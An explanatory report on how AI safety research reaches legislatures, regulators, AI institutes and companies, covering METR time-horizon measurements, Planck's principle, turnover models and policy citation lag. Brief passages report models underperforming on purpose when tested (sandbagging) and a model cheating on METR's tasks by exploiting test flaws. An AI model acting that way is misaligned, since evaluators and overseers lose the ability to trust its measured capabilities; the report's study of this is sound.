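# How AI Safety Expertise Reaches the Institutions That Govern Frontier AI, and What Slows It

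## The institutions, the expertise and how delay is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. AI safety expertise is knowledge of how such systems can cause serious harm, how to test for it and how to reduce it. Much of this knowledge comes from test results. For example, researchers might run a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, and find that the model can write working attack software. These researchers work in universities, non-profits, government laboratories and the AI companies themselves. Whether anything changes as a result depends mostly on other people, in institutions with very different powers.

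### Who can decide what

Legislatures can pass laws that oblige developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents, and they approve the budgets of the public bodies that would check compliance. Legislatures rarely rule on individual models. A parliament that learns in March of a dangerous product can summon an executive to a hearing in April, but it is unlikely to have passed a law by then.

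Regulators apply the law to particular companies. Where the statute allows, they can demand documents, investigate and impose fines. Standards bodies work out the technical details, such as what counts as an adequate test. Their standards are usually voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them.

Government AI institutes are newer. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025). Both employ specialists who test models, sometimes before release, and advise the rest of government. Neither began with the power to stop a release, and both have relied on agreements with developers for early access.

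Finally, company executives and boards hold the most direct power of all, because they decide whether to train a model, which tests to run, when to release it and to whom. Many companies have adopted a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The report also found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

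### Five stages of uptake

Suppose a research team tests a new model and finds that it can help a moderately skilled attacker break into a company's network. Uptake is the passage of that finding into an institution's beliefs, staffing, rules or practice. It has five stages:

1. The institution hears of the finding. An official reads the paper, or the developer sends over the results.
2. It believes the finding. The people in charge accept that the model really does help attackers.
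3. It has the staff and access to act. Someone on the payroll can repeat the test, and the developer lets them use the model.
4. It writes the finding into a rule, for instance that developers must run a cyberattack test before release.
5. It applies the rule. Somebody checks the next model, and a bad result has consequences.

Delay can arise at any of these points. Developers keep many of their internal test results private, so a regulator may never hear about the cyberattack test if a developer ran it.

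It is hard to know whether to believe a test result, and doubt is often reasonable. Bengio and colleagues describe tests that models can pass by using shortcuts, and scores that fail to predict how models behave in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in some experiments they have underperformed when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that fails the cyberattack test may therefore still be dangerous, while one that passes may have done so on a practice network that nobody was defending.

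An institution that believes the result may still have no one able to check it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outsiders can't build their own copy and depend on the developer for access. Procedures cause further delay because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. Even a rule in force may do little, because limited incident reporting makes it hard to tell whether companies follow their safety practices or whether the practices work.

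These delays can have four causes: people may not accept the finding, the organisation may lack staff or access, its procedures may be slow to change, or nobody may have a political reason to act. The last can cause delay anywhere, but it is clearest when a bill dies or a regulator doesn't enforce a rule. The causes need very different remedies. For example, hiring engineers won't help if a legislature has the facts but doesn't want the bill.

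For the same reason, anyone who claims that government "lags by five years" has to specify which stage they are measuring. Citation lag is the time between a paper's publication and its first citation in a policy document, meaning a report, guideline, hearing record or similar text from a government, an international body or a think tank. If a ministry cites the cyberattack paper eight months after it came out, somebody on the drafting team had heard of it by then, but the minister may not have believed it. The date of a law shows when a rule was written, though legislators may have voted for it as part of a bargain over something else. A changed practice, such as a company withholding a model's hacking abilities from ordinary customers, is closest to what safety researchers want, and it can come years before any law or without one.

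The five stages would be open to a standard objection if read as a description of how institutions behave. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the habit of picturing research use as a straight line in which a decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. Legislatures write rules on matters that none of their staff understand, and an institute may hire specialists because it hasn't made up its mind. The stages are useful for locating a delay, but an institution may go through them out of order.

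### What officials use research for

Even a finding that reaches the right official can serve different purposes. In a 1979 article, Carol Weiss, who studied the use of social science in government, distinguished seven meanings of "using research". Later researchers commonly work with three.

In instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, an official reads the cyberattack result and decides because of it to require a test. In conceptual use, the finding changes how people understand a problem without settling any particular decision. For example, an official who had thought of AI risk as a matter of biased hiring software starts to see it as partly a matter of network security, and two years later drafts a different kind of bill. In symbolic use, a minister who has already decided to restrict a model, or to leave it alone, picks the study that supports the choice.

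Weiss thought the conceptual use of research was especially important. Conaway, who has spent her career between research and policy, cites an earlier Weiss article (1977) for the claim that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. She adds that this is probably far more common than the direct use people assume is the norm.

If that is right, citation counts err in both directions. Conceptual use may leave no citation, since the official who drafts that bill two years later may not remember where the idea came from. Symbolic use adds a citation to a document even though the people who wrote it learned nothing from the paper.

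### A clock for delays

A two-year delay matters more when the regulated technology is changing quickly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes a well-known measure of AI's pace of change, based on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

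*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human length. For some tasks it has to estimate this length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating a task's human length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

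On the original task set, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 can work alone for that long, or that it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

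The doubling time of AI models' time horizons is what matters for measuring delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports one doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly quickening to every four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days, a little over four months, for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, also gives four months. Some of the apparent quickening comes from the new tasks, because the old set gave 165 days for models since 2023. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, after publishing these numbers.

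Doubling times of seven months and four months are both defensible, and the choice between them makes a large difference. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d* during a delay of *L* months.

| Length of delay | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
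| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |

If a law takes two years from first draft to first inspection, then at the slower growth rate the models inspected would have a time horizon eleven times as long as that of the models its drafters had in mind. These multiples apply to the kind of task METR uses and don't measure danger.

The estimates for individual models are also rough. METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable. It is running out of hard tasks. The enlarged set had only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR (2026) tested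 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model also cheated, exploiting flaws in the tests so often that the result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

One of the measure's main authors complained in METR (2026) that readers overstate its precision. He stands by the long-run slope but puts much less weight on any one model's score. He reported that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

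Some critics would discard the METR measure entirely. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR's author partly answers this by noting that task lengths vary by a factor of roughly 10,000, so random errors in the human times barely change the doubling time. He concedes that a consistent error on the long tasks could distort the recent trend.

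Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a more difficult objection because it uses records of real work. He calculates that on research tasks inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only when the work would take a human up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks imply tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. That finding covers only four months at one company, and the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. Still, it is a reason to treat the four-month doubling time as a measure of progress on tidy, checkable tasks.

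METR's later evidence is mixed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had also asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff judged useful. Earlier that month, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If other developers are speeding up in the same way, even four months may be too long an interval to measure delay against.

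### When waiting is reasonable

Institutions take risks both by acting early and by waiting, so the table alone doesn't show that they should act as early as they can. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, which arises because capabilities change fast and evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

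Early rules do become outdated. Some governments have used a training compute threshold, which applies legal requirements based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers have since made large gains by letting models do more computing while they work on an answer, which the threshold doesn't count. It could therefore miss the model in the cyberattack example.

Waiting also has drawbacks, which can be serious even over a few months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had not waited for the next yearly edition. They cited a rise in the time horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. One way to ease the dilemma is to plan for revisions when writing the rules. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes reviews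 every three or six months, with stricter controls that start automatically once a model shows a given capability. He hasn't tested the scheme, and it needs specialist staff, which many public bodies lack.

So delay is not always a fault. AISI may save the government from a bad rule by holding back its advice for a month to repeat the cyberattack test with better tools, but nobody gains anything if the same paper lies unread at a regulator for a month. Since both delays are the same length, telling them apart requires knowing at which stage the finding stopped, what the institution was doing in the meantime, and whether the evidence it already had was good enough to act on.

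## Does acceptance wait for a new generation? Planck's claim and its tests

A finding can reach an institution and go unused because the people in charge won't believe it. If they never will, it will stay unused until other people replace them. The German physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific idea wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. This claim is known as Planck's principle, and "science advances one funeral at a time" is a popular later paraphrase.

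If the principle held for legislatures and AI companies, explaining test results to the people now in charge would be mostly wasted effort, and the delay would depend on how quickly they leave.

### Planck's grievance

Planck was generalising from the reception of his own doctoral dissertation on thermodynamics, which he submitted in Munich in 1879. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical review, retells the episode and quotes his complaint that the dissertation had no effect on physicists. Hermann von Helmholtz seemed not to have read it, and Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon saw the importance of the ideas behind it, which came from Rudolf Clausius and J. Willard Gibbs, and he wrote to Gibbs to acknowledge them.

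Peter Messeri, who published a study of the principle in 1988, thought Planck's own case illustrated it poorly. Planck's dates are sketchy, but they suggest that little more than ten years passed between his first attempts to win recognition and what he called universal acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposing school, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

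Planck's remark also combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that older people are slower to accept new ideas. The second is that leading figures, whatever their age, keep rivals out of a field for as long as they are in it. The third is that people can't really accept an idea that conflicts with what they learned at the start of their careers.

These claims would call for different remedies in a parliament. If the obstacle is age, parties should pick younger candidates. If it is eminence, replacing two or three committee chairs might be enough. If it is training, a newly elected sixty-year-old engineer may accept a result that a thirty-year-old lawyer can't.

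### Older scientists and new theories

Scientists have often expected their elders to resist new ideas. Nintil's blog essay *age and science* collects examples. Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory of burning replaced phlogiston theory, took comfort in the young people who were studying chemistry without prejudice. Charles Darwin looked to "young and rising naturalists" for a fair hearing. His ally Thomas Huxley suggested strangling men of science at sixty.

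Darwin's readers mostly didn't divide by age. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) looked at when British scientists accepted evolution after *On the Origin of Species* was published in 1859. For the great majority of those who had accepted it by 1869, age in 1859 had no relation to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were older, by almost ten years on average. Age therefore helps predict who will accept an idea last, but a scientific community can adopt the idea before those last few members do.

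McCann's study of the oxygen theory, which compared authors' ages with their use of the theory in papers from 1760 to 1795, found a stronger effect of age. Younger authors used the theory more, but only after 1785, when most of the field was switching. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. McCann also argued that the rising average age of British scientists slowed acceptance in Britain, even among young scientists. That looks more like pressure from senior colleagues than like individuals becoming less open to new ideas as they age.

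The clearest evidence against the claim about age comes from geology. Until the 1960s most geologists believed that the continents stayed in place. Plate tectonics replaced this belief with the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists working on relevant problems in the 1960s to identify the year each adopted the idea of a mobile crust. Those who had adopted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. The gap was 23 years for those who adopted it in 1964. The gap began to close in 1966, when opinion turned in favour of the theory, and then reversed.

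Messeri's explanation is that adopting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger people, who are less committed to the old view, adopt it faster. The same reasoning could apply in a government department, where a junior official may privately accept an unwelcome finding about AI years before it is safe to say so in a meeting.

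Geologists also changed their minds quickly. James Trefil, writing for the American Physical Society, says that overwhelming data arrived in the mid-1960s and geologists accepted moving continents in less than five years, far too short a time for one generation to replace another. Alfred Wegener had proposed the idea decades earlier and met with hostility, but Trefil points out that his version made some false predictions and did not convincingly explain what moved the continents. His critics had reasons to wait for a better theory, so stubbornness does not explain the whole delay.

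All these studies share the weakness of covering only theories that won. Nobody can date the acceptance of a correct theory that senior scientists suppressed, so the historical record probably makes science look more open than it is. Even so, the record counts against the claim about age. Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities, quotes Wray (2023) as calling Planck's principle "a myth". That is roughly right for age alone, but it doesn't extend to eminence.

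### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) suggest that powerful people have more influence over ordinary research than over revolutionary theories, where earlier researchers had looked for obstruction. Scientists have a lot to lose by ignoring a revolutionary theory, whereas in ordinary research many respectable ideas compete and none is obviously right. Most findings about AI risk are of this ordinary kind, such as a new test result that somebody can dispute.

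They measured that influence using the deaths of leading researchers, because such a death removes one person from a field at a moment that usually has little to do with how the field is going. Of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they studied the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61, and 41% of the deaths were sudden.

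They next defined each scientist's field. For every paper on which the scientist was the last author (in biology, normally the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, they collected the papers most similar to it in subject. An algorithm run by the US National Library of Medicine matched the papers by keywords, titles and abstracts, without using data on who cited whom or who had worked together. This gave 3,076 small subfields, with about 76 papers each on average by the year of the death.

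For comparison, they defined 31,142 subfields in the same way around 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched these on the journal and year of the starting paper, its number of authors and citations, and the scientist's age. They then compared the change in publication after a death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it more believable that the deaths caused the later difference.

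Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while those by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Total output in the subfield rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase among non-collaborators kept growing and after five years was large enough to offset the collaborators' decline.

The additional papers were unusually good, judging by citations. The number of papers that ended up in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. The additional papers dealt with central questions in the subfield but drew on more recent work from outside it, and they seldom cited the dead scientist.

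Most of the newcomers were established researchers from neighbouring fields. Few were young scientists starting out or rivals already in the subfield. Training may matter here, since the newcomers had trained on other problems. Age seems to matter less. Most of the effect came from scientists who died relatively young, and deaths at an advanced age made little difference. If the rigid opinions of older scientists had been holding the subfields back, their deaths should have had the larger effect.

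The dead scientists had hardly any formal power to exclude people. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading scientist. In support, they found a rise of about 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited scientists and only about 4% after the deaths of the others.

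Collaborators could sometimes keep a field closed to outsiders after the death. Where more of them sat on grant panels, non-collaborators' papers didn't increase. A weaker version of this pattern appeared in tight-knit subfields and where collaborators wrote many editorials or held much of the grant money. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and they are correlations, so this is the least secure part of the study.

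Newcomers can also struggle to get in for reasons unrelated to age or eminence. Nintil notes that first-time applicants for NIH grants did worse than established ones, but young applicants didn't do worse than old ones. Nearly 16% of applicants classed as new investigators were over 55. A likely reason first-time applicants did worse is that writing a successful application is a skill people learn by doing it, as is drafting an amendment or briefing a minister.

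These results don't prove that the eminent scientists did harm. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant figure may also help a young field by giving it common methods. Azoulay and colleagues therefore draw no policy conclusions, and they warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. They expect insiders to take over a field when its research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Frontier AI needs more expensive equipment than almost any biology, so the departure of an AI company's leader may create fewer opportunities for outsiders than the death of an eminent biologist.

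### When seniors choose their successors

Turnover helps only if the newcomers think differently, and in many institutions the people at the top decide who joins them. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) models what happens then. Its title refers to experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared a jar. One species always died out, but not always the less fit one. The beetles ate eggs and preferred the other species' eggs to their own, so whichever species gained a lead in numbers tended to keep it.

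In the model, beetles become professors. Some hold a new theory, which is closer to the truth, and the rest hold an old one. Each trains students who share his or her view, and nobody ever changes sides. A randomly chosen professor then decides whether a student gets a permanent post. Four quantities determine the result:

- α is the chance that an unbiased assessor rejects a believer in the new theory.
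- β is the chance that an unbiased assessor accepts a believer in the old one.
- *J* = 1 − α − β measures how well the assessment separates the two. If *J* is zero, it can't tell them apart.
- ε is bias. Assessors add ε to the chance of a candidate who agrees with them and subtract it from the chance of one who doesn't.

Let σ be the share of professors who hold the new theory. Believers in the new theory then have an advantage in getting posts of

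*J* + 2(2σ − 1)ε

over believers in the old. If this is positive, the new theory gains ground, and if it is negative, the new theory loses ground. When ε is no more than half of *J*, the advantage is positive whatever σ is, and the truth wins eventually. With more bias than that, the outcome depends on whether the new theory starts above a threshold:

σ* = ½(1 − *J*/2ε)

Suppose unbiased assessors would accept 60% of candidates who hold the new theory and 40% of those who hold the old one, so *J* is 0.2, and suppose ε is also 0.2. The threshold is then 25% of professors. If only 10% of professors hold the new theory, its candidates get posts 44% of the time and their rivals 56%, even though the rivals' work is worse on average. The new theory eventually dies out, whereas it would have taken over if it had started with 30% of professors.

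The rate at which professors retire doesn't appear in either formula because retirement reduces both camps in the same proportion. In an organisation of fixed size, faster retirement means faster promotion, which only brings the same result sooner. The deaths of older professors, which Planck's principle relies on, therefore don't help a new idea if the surviving professors choose the replacements.

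A better test can rescue the new theory. In the example, with 10% support, *J* would have to rise from 0.2 to just above 0.32. Akerlof and Michaillat cite Galileo's telescopes. Astronomers had been able to explain away awkward observations by adding complications to the Earth-centred system, and better telescopes made this much harder. Similarly, AI safety tests are still so unreliable that an assessor who dislikes a result can usually find a respectable reason to dismiss it.

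Akerlof and Michaillat extend the argument to hierarchies where each level picks its new members from the one below. If there are many levels, bias can fill the top with people who hold the worse belief. Civil services and large companies promote in roughly this way. The result is theoretical, however, and comes from a working paper. It also assumes that nobody changes sides, but some of the geologists did.

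### How fast governments and companies change their members

Legislators, officials and executives usually leave office because they lose elections, reach the end of an appointment or resign, rather than because they die. Separating the effects of these departures from those of persuasion helps show how departures change an institution's beliefs.

Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, think that tests of Planck's principle disagree partly because some researchers counted arrivals and others counted departures. Their method divides any change in a group's average into the parts due to arrivals, departures and changes among those who stay.

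Suppose a committee has 100 members, 40 of whom accept a finding. Over a year, ten members leave, two of whom accepted it, and ten arrive, seven of whom accept it. Nine of the 90 who stay change their minds and accept it, which brings the total to 54. Persuasion accounts for nine of the 14 percentage points gained. Arrivals account for three, because newcomers make up a tenth of the committee and their acceptance rate is 30 points above the original 40%. Departures account for the other two, because the tenth who left had an acceptance rate 20 points below it.

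Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors explained more of the change in topics than authors switching topics did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. This gives the claim about training some support, since novelists apparently keep to the topics they started with. But no experiment shows a novelist to be wrong. Legislators probably fall between novelists and geologists, because they see evidence but face few consequences for ignoring it.

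The speed of turnover is easy to calculate. If a share *r* of members leaves each year and everyone is equally likely to go, half of the members are new after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*) years.

That comes to 6.6 years if 10% leave each year and 2.4 years if 25% do.

Real legislatures are mostly at the slow end. The US House of Representatives had a little over 60 newcomers among its 435 members after the 2024 election, and about 90 after the 2018 election. British voters elected 140 first-time members to the 650-seat House of Commons in 2019, two and a half years after the previous election, and 335 in 2024, after another four and a half years. The political appointees who run US departments turn over faster. A new president has about 4,000 such posts to fill, and Senate-confirmed appointees tend to stay for two to three years.

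The table converts these rounded figures to annual rates, assuming that appointees stay 2.5 years on average. The last two columns show how many times AI models' time horizons would double, at the slower and faster rates given earlier, while half the members were replaced.

| Institution | Share replaced per year | Years until half are new | Doublings, one every 7 months | Doublings, one every 4 months |
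|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, at the 2024 rate | 7.5% | 8.9 | 15 | 27 |
| US House, at the 2018 rate | 11% | 6.0 | 10 | 18 |
| House of Commons, at the 2019 rate | 9% | 7.2 | 12 | 22 |
| House of Commons, at the 2024 rate | 15% | 4.4 | 7 | 13 |
| Senate-confirmed US appointees | 33% | 1.7 | 3 | 5 |

Nobody knows whether either trend in AI will last for nine years. But ten doublings are a thousandfold increase, so a legislature that could learn only by replacing its members could not keep up. Persuasion might also be too slow. The geologists' switch took five years, which is quick for science but still long enough for more than eight doublings at the slower rate.

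The wait for new members is probably longer than the table suggests, because members do not all have the same chance of leaving. Marginal seats change hands often while safe ones rarely do, so some of each year's departures are recent arrivals. Turnover also comes in bursts at elections, so a finding published just after one has to wait for the next.

The effect of turnover also depends on what newcomers believe. Suppose that 40% of a legislature accepts a finding, that 10% of members leave each year, and that nobody changes their mind. If every newcomer accepts the finding, a majority will accept it after 1.7 years. If 60% of newcomers accept it, reaching a majority takes 6.6 years, and if only 45% do, a majority never accepts it. Voters rarely choose candidates for their views on AI testing, so there is no strong reason to expect newcomers to be much better informed than the members they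 replace.

They needn't be young, either. The average member of the US House was about 58 when Congress opened in January 2025, and the average senator about 64. The studies of Darwin's readers and of the geologists give little support for blaming Congress's slowness on AI on its members' age. Long-serving members with safe seats may be better placed to take up an unpopular cause, as the senior geologists were.

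Senior figures are a more plausible obstacle in a legislature than in a laboratory because their position gives them formal powers. A committee chair can often decide whether a bill gets a hearing, while hardly any of the 452 scientists had that kind of control over a rival's paper. A chair's retirement may therefore matter more than the arrival of fifty new members. House Republicans have limited their committee chairs to three terms, or six years, since the 1990s, but a chair who takes over when a finding appears could still outlast several generations of AI models.

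Permanent civil servants pose a different problem. Many stay in government for decades but change jobs every few years, and an official who has spent two years learning to read a capability evaluation may then move to transport policy. This turnover slows uptake because the person leaving is the one who had accepted the finding. In the committee example, such departures would make a negative contribution.

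The same can happen in AI companies. An employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger has a reason to resign, and each such resignation leaves the remaining staff more comfortable with the danger on average. There may be little turnover at the top. Founders can run a company for decades and have a large say in choosing its senior staff, which is close to the arrangement in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. Outside investors or a board can break this pattern if they have enough votes.

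Governments can avoid the wait by founding a new body. When the UK government set up what became AISI in 2023, it could hire people who already knew how to test AI models, without waiting for anyone to retire. In the model, this amounts to choosing the starting share of believers directly instead of hoping that it gradually passes the threshold.

A new institute that only gives advice still needs a minister or a legislature to act on it, and founding the institute does not make them accept new ideas any sooner. The founders' choices also tend to persist. If the first directors all hold the same view of AI risk, whichever view it is, and hire people like themselves, the institute will keep that view after the evidence has turned against it.

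## How fast governments take up research: citation records and field experiments

New members and new institutes speed up the adoption of a finding only if disbelief is delaying it. To find out what causes delays, some researchers count how often and how soon policy documents cite scientific papers. Others run field experiments in which they give officials a finding and track what the government does with it. The citation records cover millions of papers but show only that a document cited them. Although the experiments cover just a few cheap measures, such as reminder letters to taxpayers, they track whether the government changes its practice.

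### Three measures of the delay

Most of the citation research uses Overton, a database of policy documents. Its software finds the references in each document and matches them to academic papers.

In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) calculated each paper's age when a policy document cited it. (Adie works for Overton, the company.) The average was about ten years. It barely changed between documents from 2000 and 2020, and it was much the same in every broad field of research. If this meant that research takes ten years to reach governments, a 2026 report on AI policy would rest on work from 2016, a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

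The average age of a report's references can be high because old papers stay useful, even if governments took them up quickly. Suppose a health ministry's 2026 report cites papers from 2025, 2020, 2014 and 2001. Their average age is 11 years, yet another ministry may have cited the 2001 paper as early as 2003, and others every year since.

Citation lag, the time from a paper's publication to its first policy citation, is a closer measure of how fast governments take up research. In *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow*, Taylor (2023) followed 7,739 papers published from 2008 to 2013 by researchers at eight British universities, checking the Altmetric database six times between 2013 and 2021. Hardly any had a policy citation in their first few years. A paper was most likely to get its first one five to seven years after publication, and some got theirs as late as the thirteenth year.

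*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) found a much shorter lag, averaging one to two years in most fields. It covered only intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Bank, and papers and documents from 2015 to 2023.

That short window explains much of the difference. Suppose five papers from 2018 are first cited in policy documents after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 years, an average lag of five years. A researcher whose data stop in 2023 sees only the first three citations and calculates an average of 2.3 years. For a paper from 2021, that researcher could record a lag of at most two years. Asatani and colleagues acknowledge that their window gives shorter lags than historical studies do.

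Taylor's figure may be off in the other direction. Only 1.1% of the 2008 papers had a policy citation after five years, compared with 5.2% of the 2013 papers. Either governments had become quicker to cite research or Altmetric had become better at finding their citations. Taylor warns that providers of such databases keep improving their methods and sometimes reprocess old documents, so a citation may appear in the data years after an official wrote it. He also took no readings between September 2014 and April 2017, and the share for the 2008 papers rose from 2.2% to 11.6% in that gap, so the timing of his peak is approximate.

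| What researchers measured | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the papers that policy documents cite | About 10 years | Old papers count again every time somebody cites them |
| When a paper is most likely to get its first policy citation | 5 to 7 years after publication | The database may have picked up some citations late |
| Average time to first citation by an intergovernmental body, 2015–2023 | 1 to 2 years | Papers whose first citation comes after 2023 don't count |

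For papers that get cited at all, the usual lag is probably between the last two figures. Even the shorter one is long for AI, because at the slower doubling rate given earlier, models' time horizons grow about elevenfold in two years and 380-fold in five.

The lag can shrink, however. Asatani and colleagues found that it nearly disappeared for everybody in one field, Covid-19 research. Officials urgently wanted answers, and they cited papers almost as soon as they came out. This suggests that much of the ordinary delay comes from a lack of demand, and that officials could read research sooner if they had a reason to.

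People often quote a 17-year delay in medicine, which they usually trace to an estimate that Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren published in 2000. The estimate covers the whole route from an original study to routine patient care, which is much longer than citation lag. Routine care is the last of the five stages of uptake, while a first citation may mark only the first. Comparing 17 years for hospitals with two years for the World Bank therefore makes the World Bank look far quicker than the evidence warrants.

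### Which papers governments cite

Citation lag describes only the papers that policy documents cite, and most papers are never cited in one. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) checked 18.3 million papers published from 2010 to 2019 against the policy documents in Overton up to June 2020. Only 3.9% had a policy citation. The share was 6.5% for papers from 2010 and 0.8% for those from 2019, which had had little time to be cited.

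Policy documents had cited 12.3% of papers in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. The lower rate needn't be a failure of government, since most papers on topics such as faster sorting methods contain nothing a ministry could use. The average is therefore weak evidence of how officials treat the few papers that do concern them.

The way AI researchers publish also lowers the number of policy citations counted for their work. Much of the field's important work first appears at conferences, and Fang and colleagues found that 0.4% of conference papers had a policy citation, against 4.4% of journal articles and 8% of review articles. They matched papers by DOI, a permanent identifier assigned by publishers. Safety findings often appear in company reports and blog posts, which usually have no DOI, so a ministry could cite a developer's test results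 many times without those citations being counted. The high figure for reviews suggests that officials may learn about AI research mainly through summaries such as Bengio and colleagues' international report.

Paywalls are a less likely obstacle. Researchers post most AI papers online for free, and in Taylor's data, policy documents were at first less likely to cite open-access papers than paywalled ones, though the gap had mostly closed by 2021.

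Few government documents cite academic research, which is another reason for caution. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Only 4.7% of government documents cited any academic research, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental bodies and 31.0% of those from think tanks. Documents about law cited research least.

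Governments may actually use less research than think tanks do. But Murat and colleagues also point out that officials may consult a study without citing it in the final text, which is how Weiss's conceptual use would look from outside. Statutes seldom have footnotes, even when their drafters have read a lot of research. Overton's software also misses some references, especially those in Chinese or Japanese documents. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a government ignored a finding.

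A paper's chance of being cited in policy also depends on who wrote it. Asatani and colleagues found that intergovernmental bodies had directly cited just 0.71% of papers since 2015, but the chance rose above 10% if any author already had eight or more papers with policy citations. In each field, they identified the top scientists who together accounted for 30% of the papers with policy citations, splitting credit for joint papers equally among co-authors. In climate modelling, this group was only 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's authors. Most of them belonged to one dense network of co-authors, and 97 had helped to write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. In most fields, papers by these top scientists also got their first policy citation sooner than other papers.

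Asatani and colleagues tested whether these scientists have more policy citations just because they work on questions that governments care about. They paired papers by the 258 with papers by other people on almost the same subject, published no more than a year apart. Of the 2,450 papers by the well-connected scientists, 50.1% had policy citations, against 28.1% of the others, a gap that subject matter can't explain.

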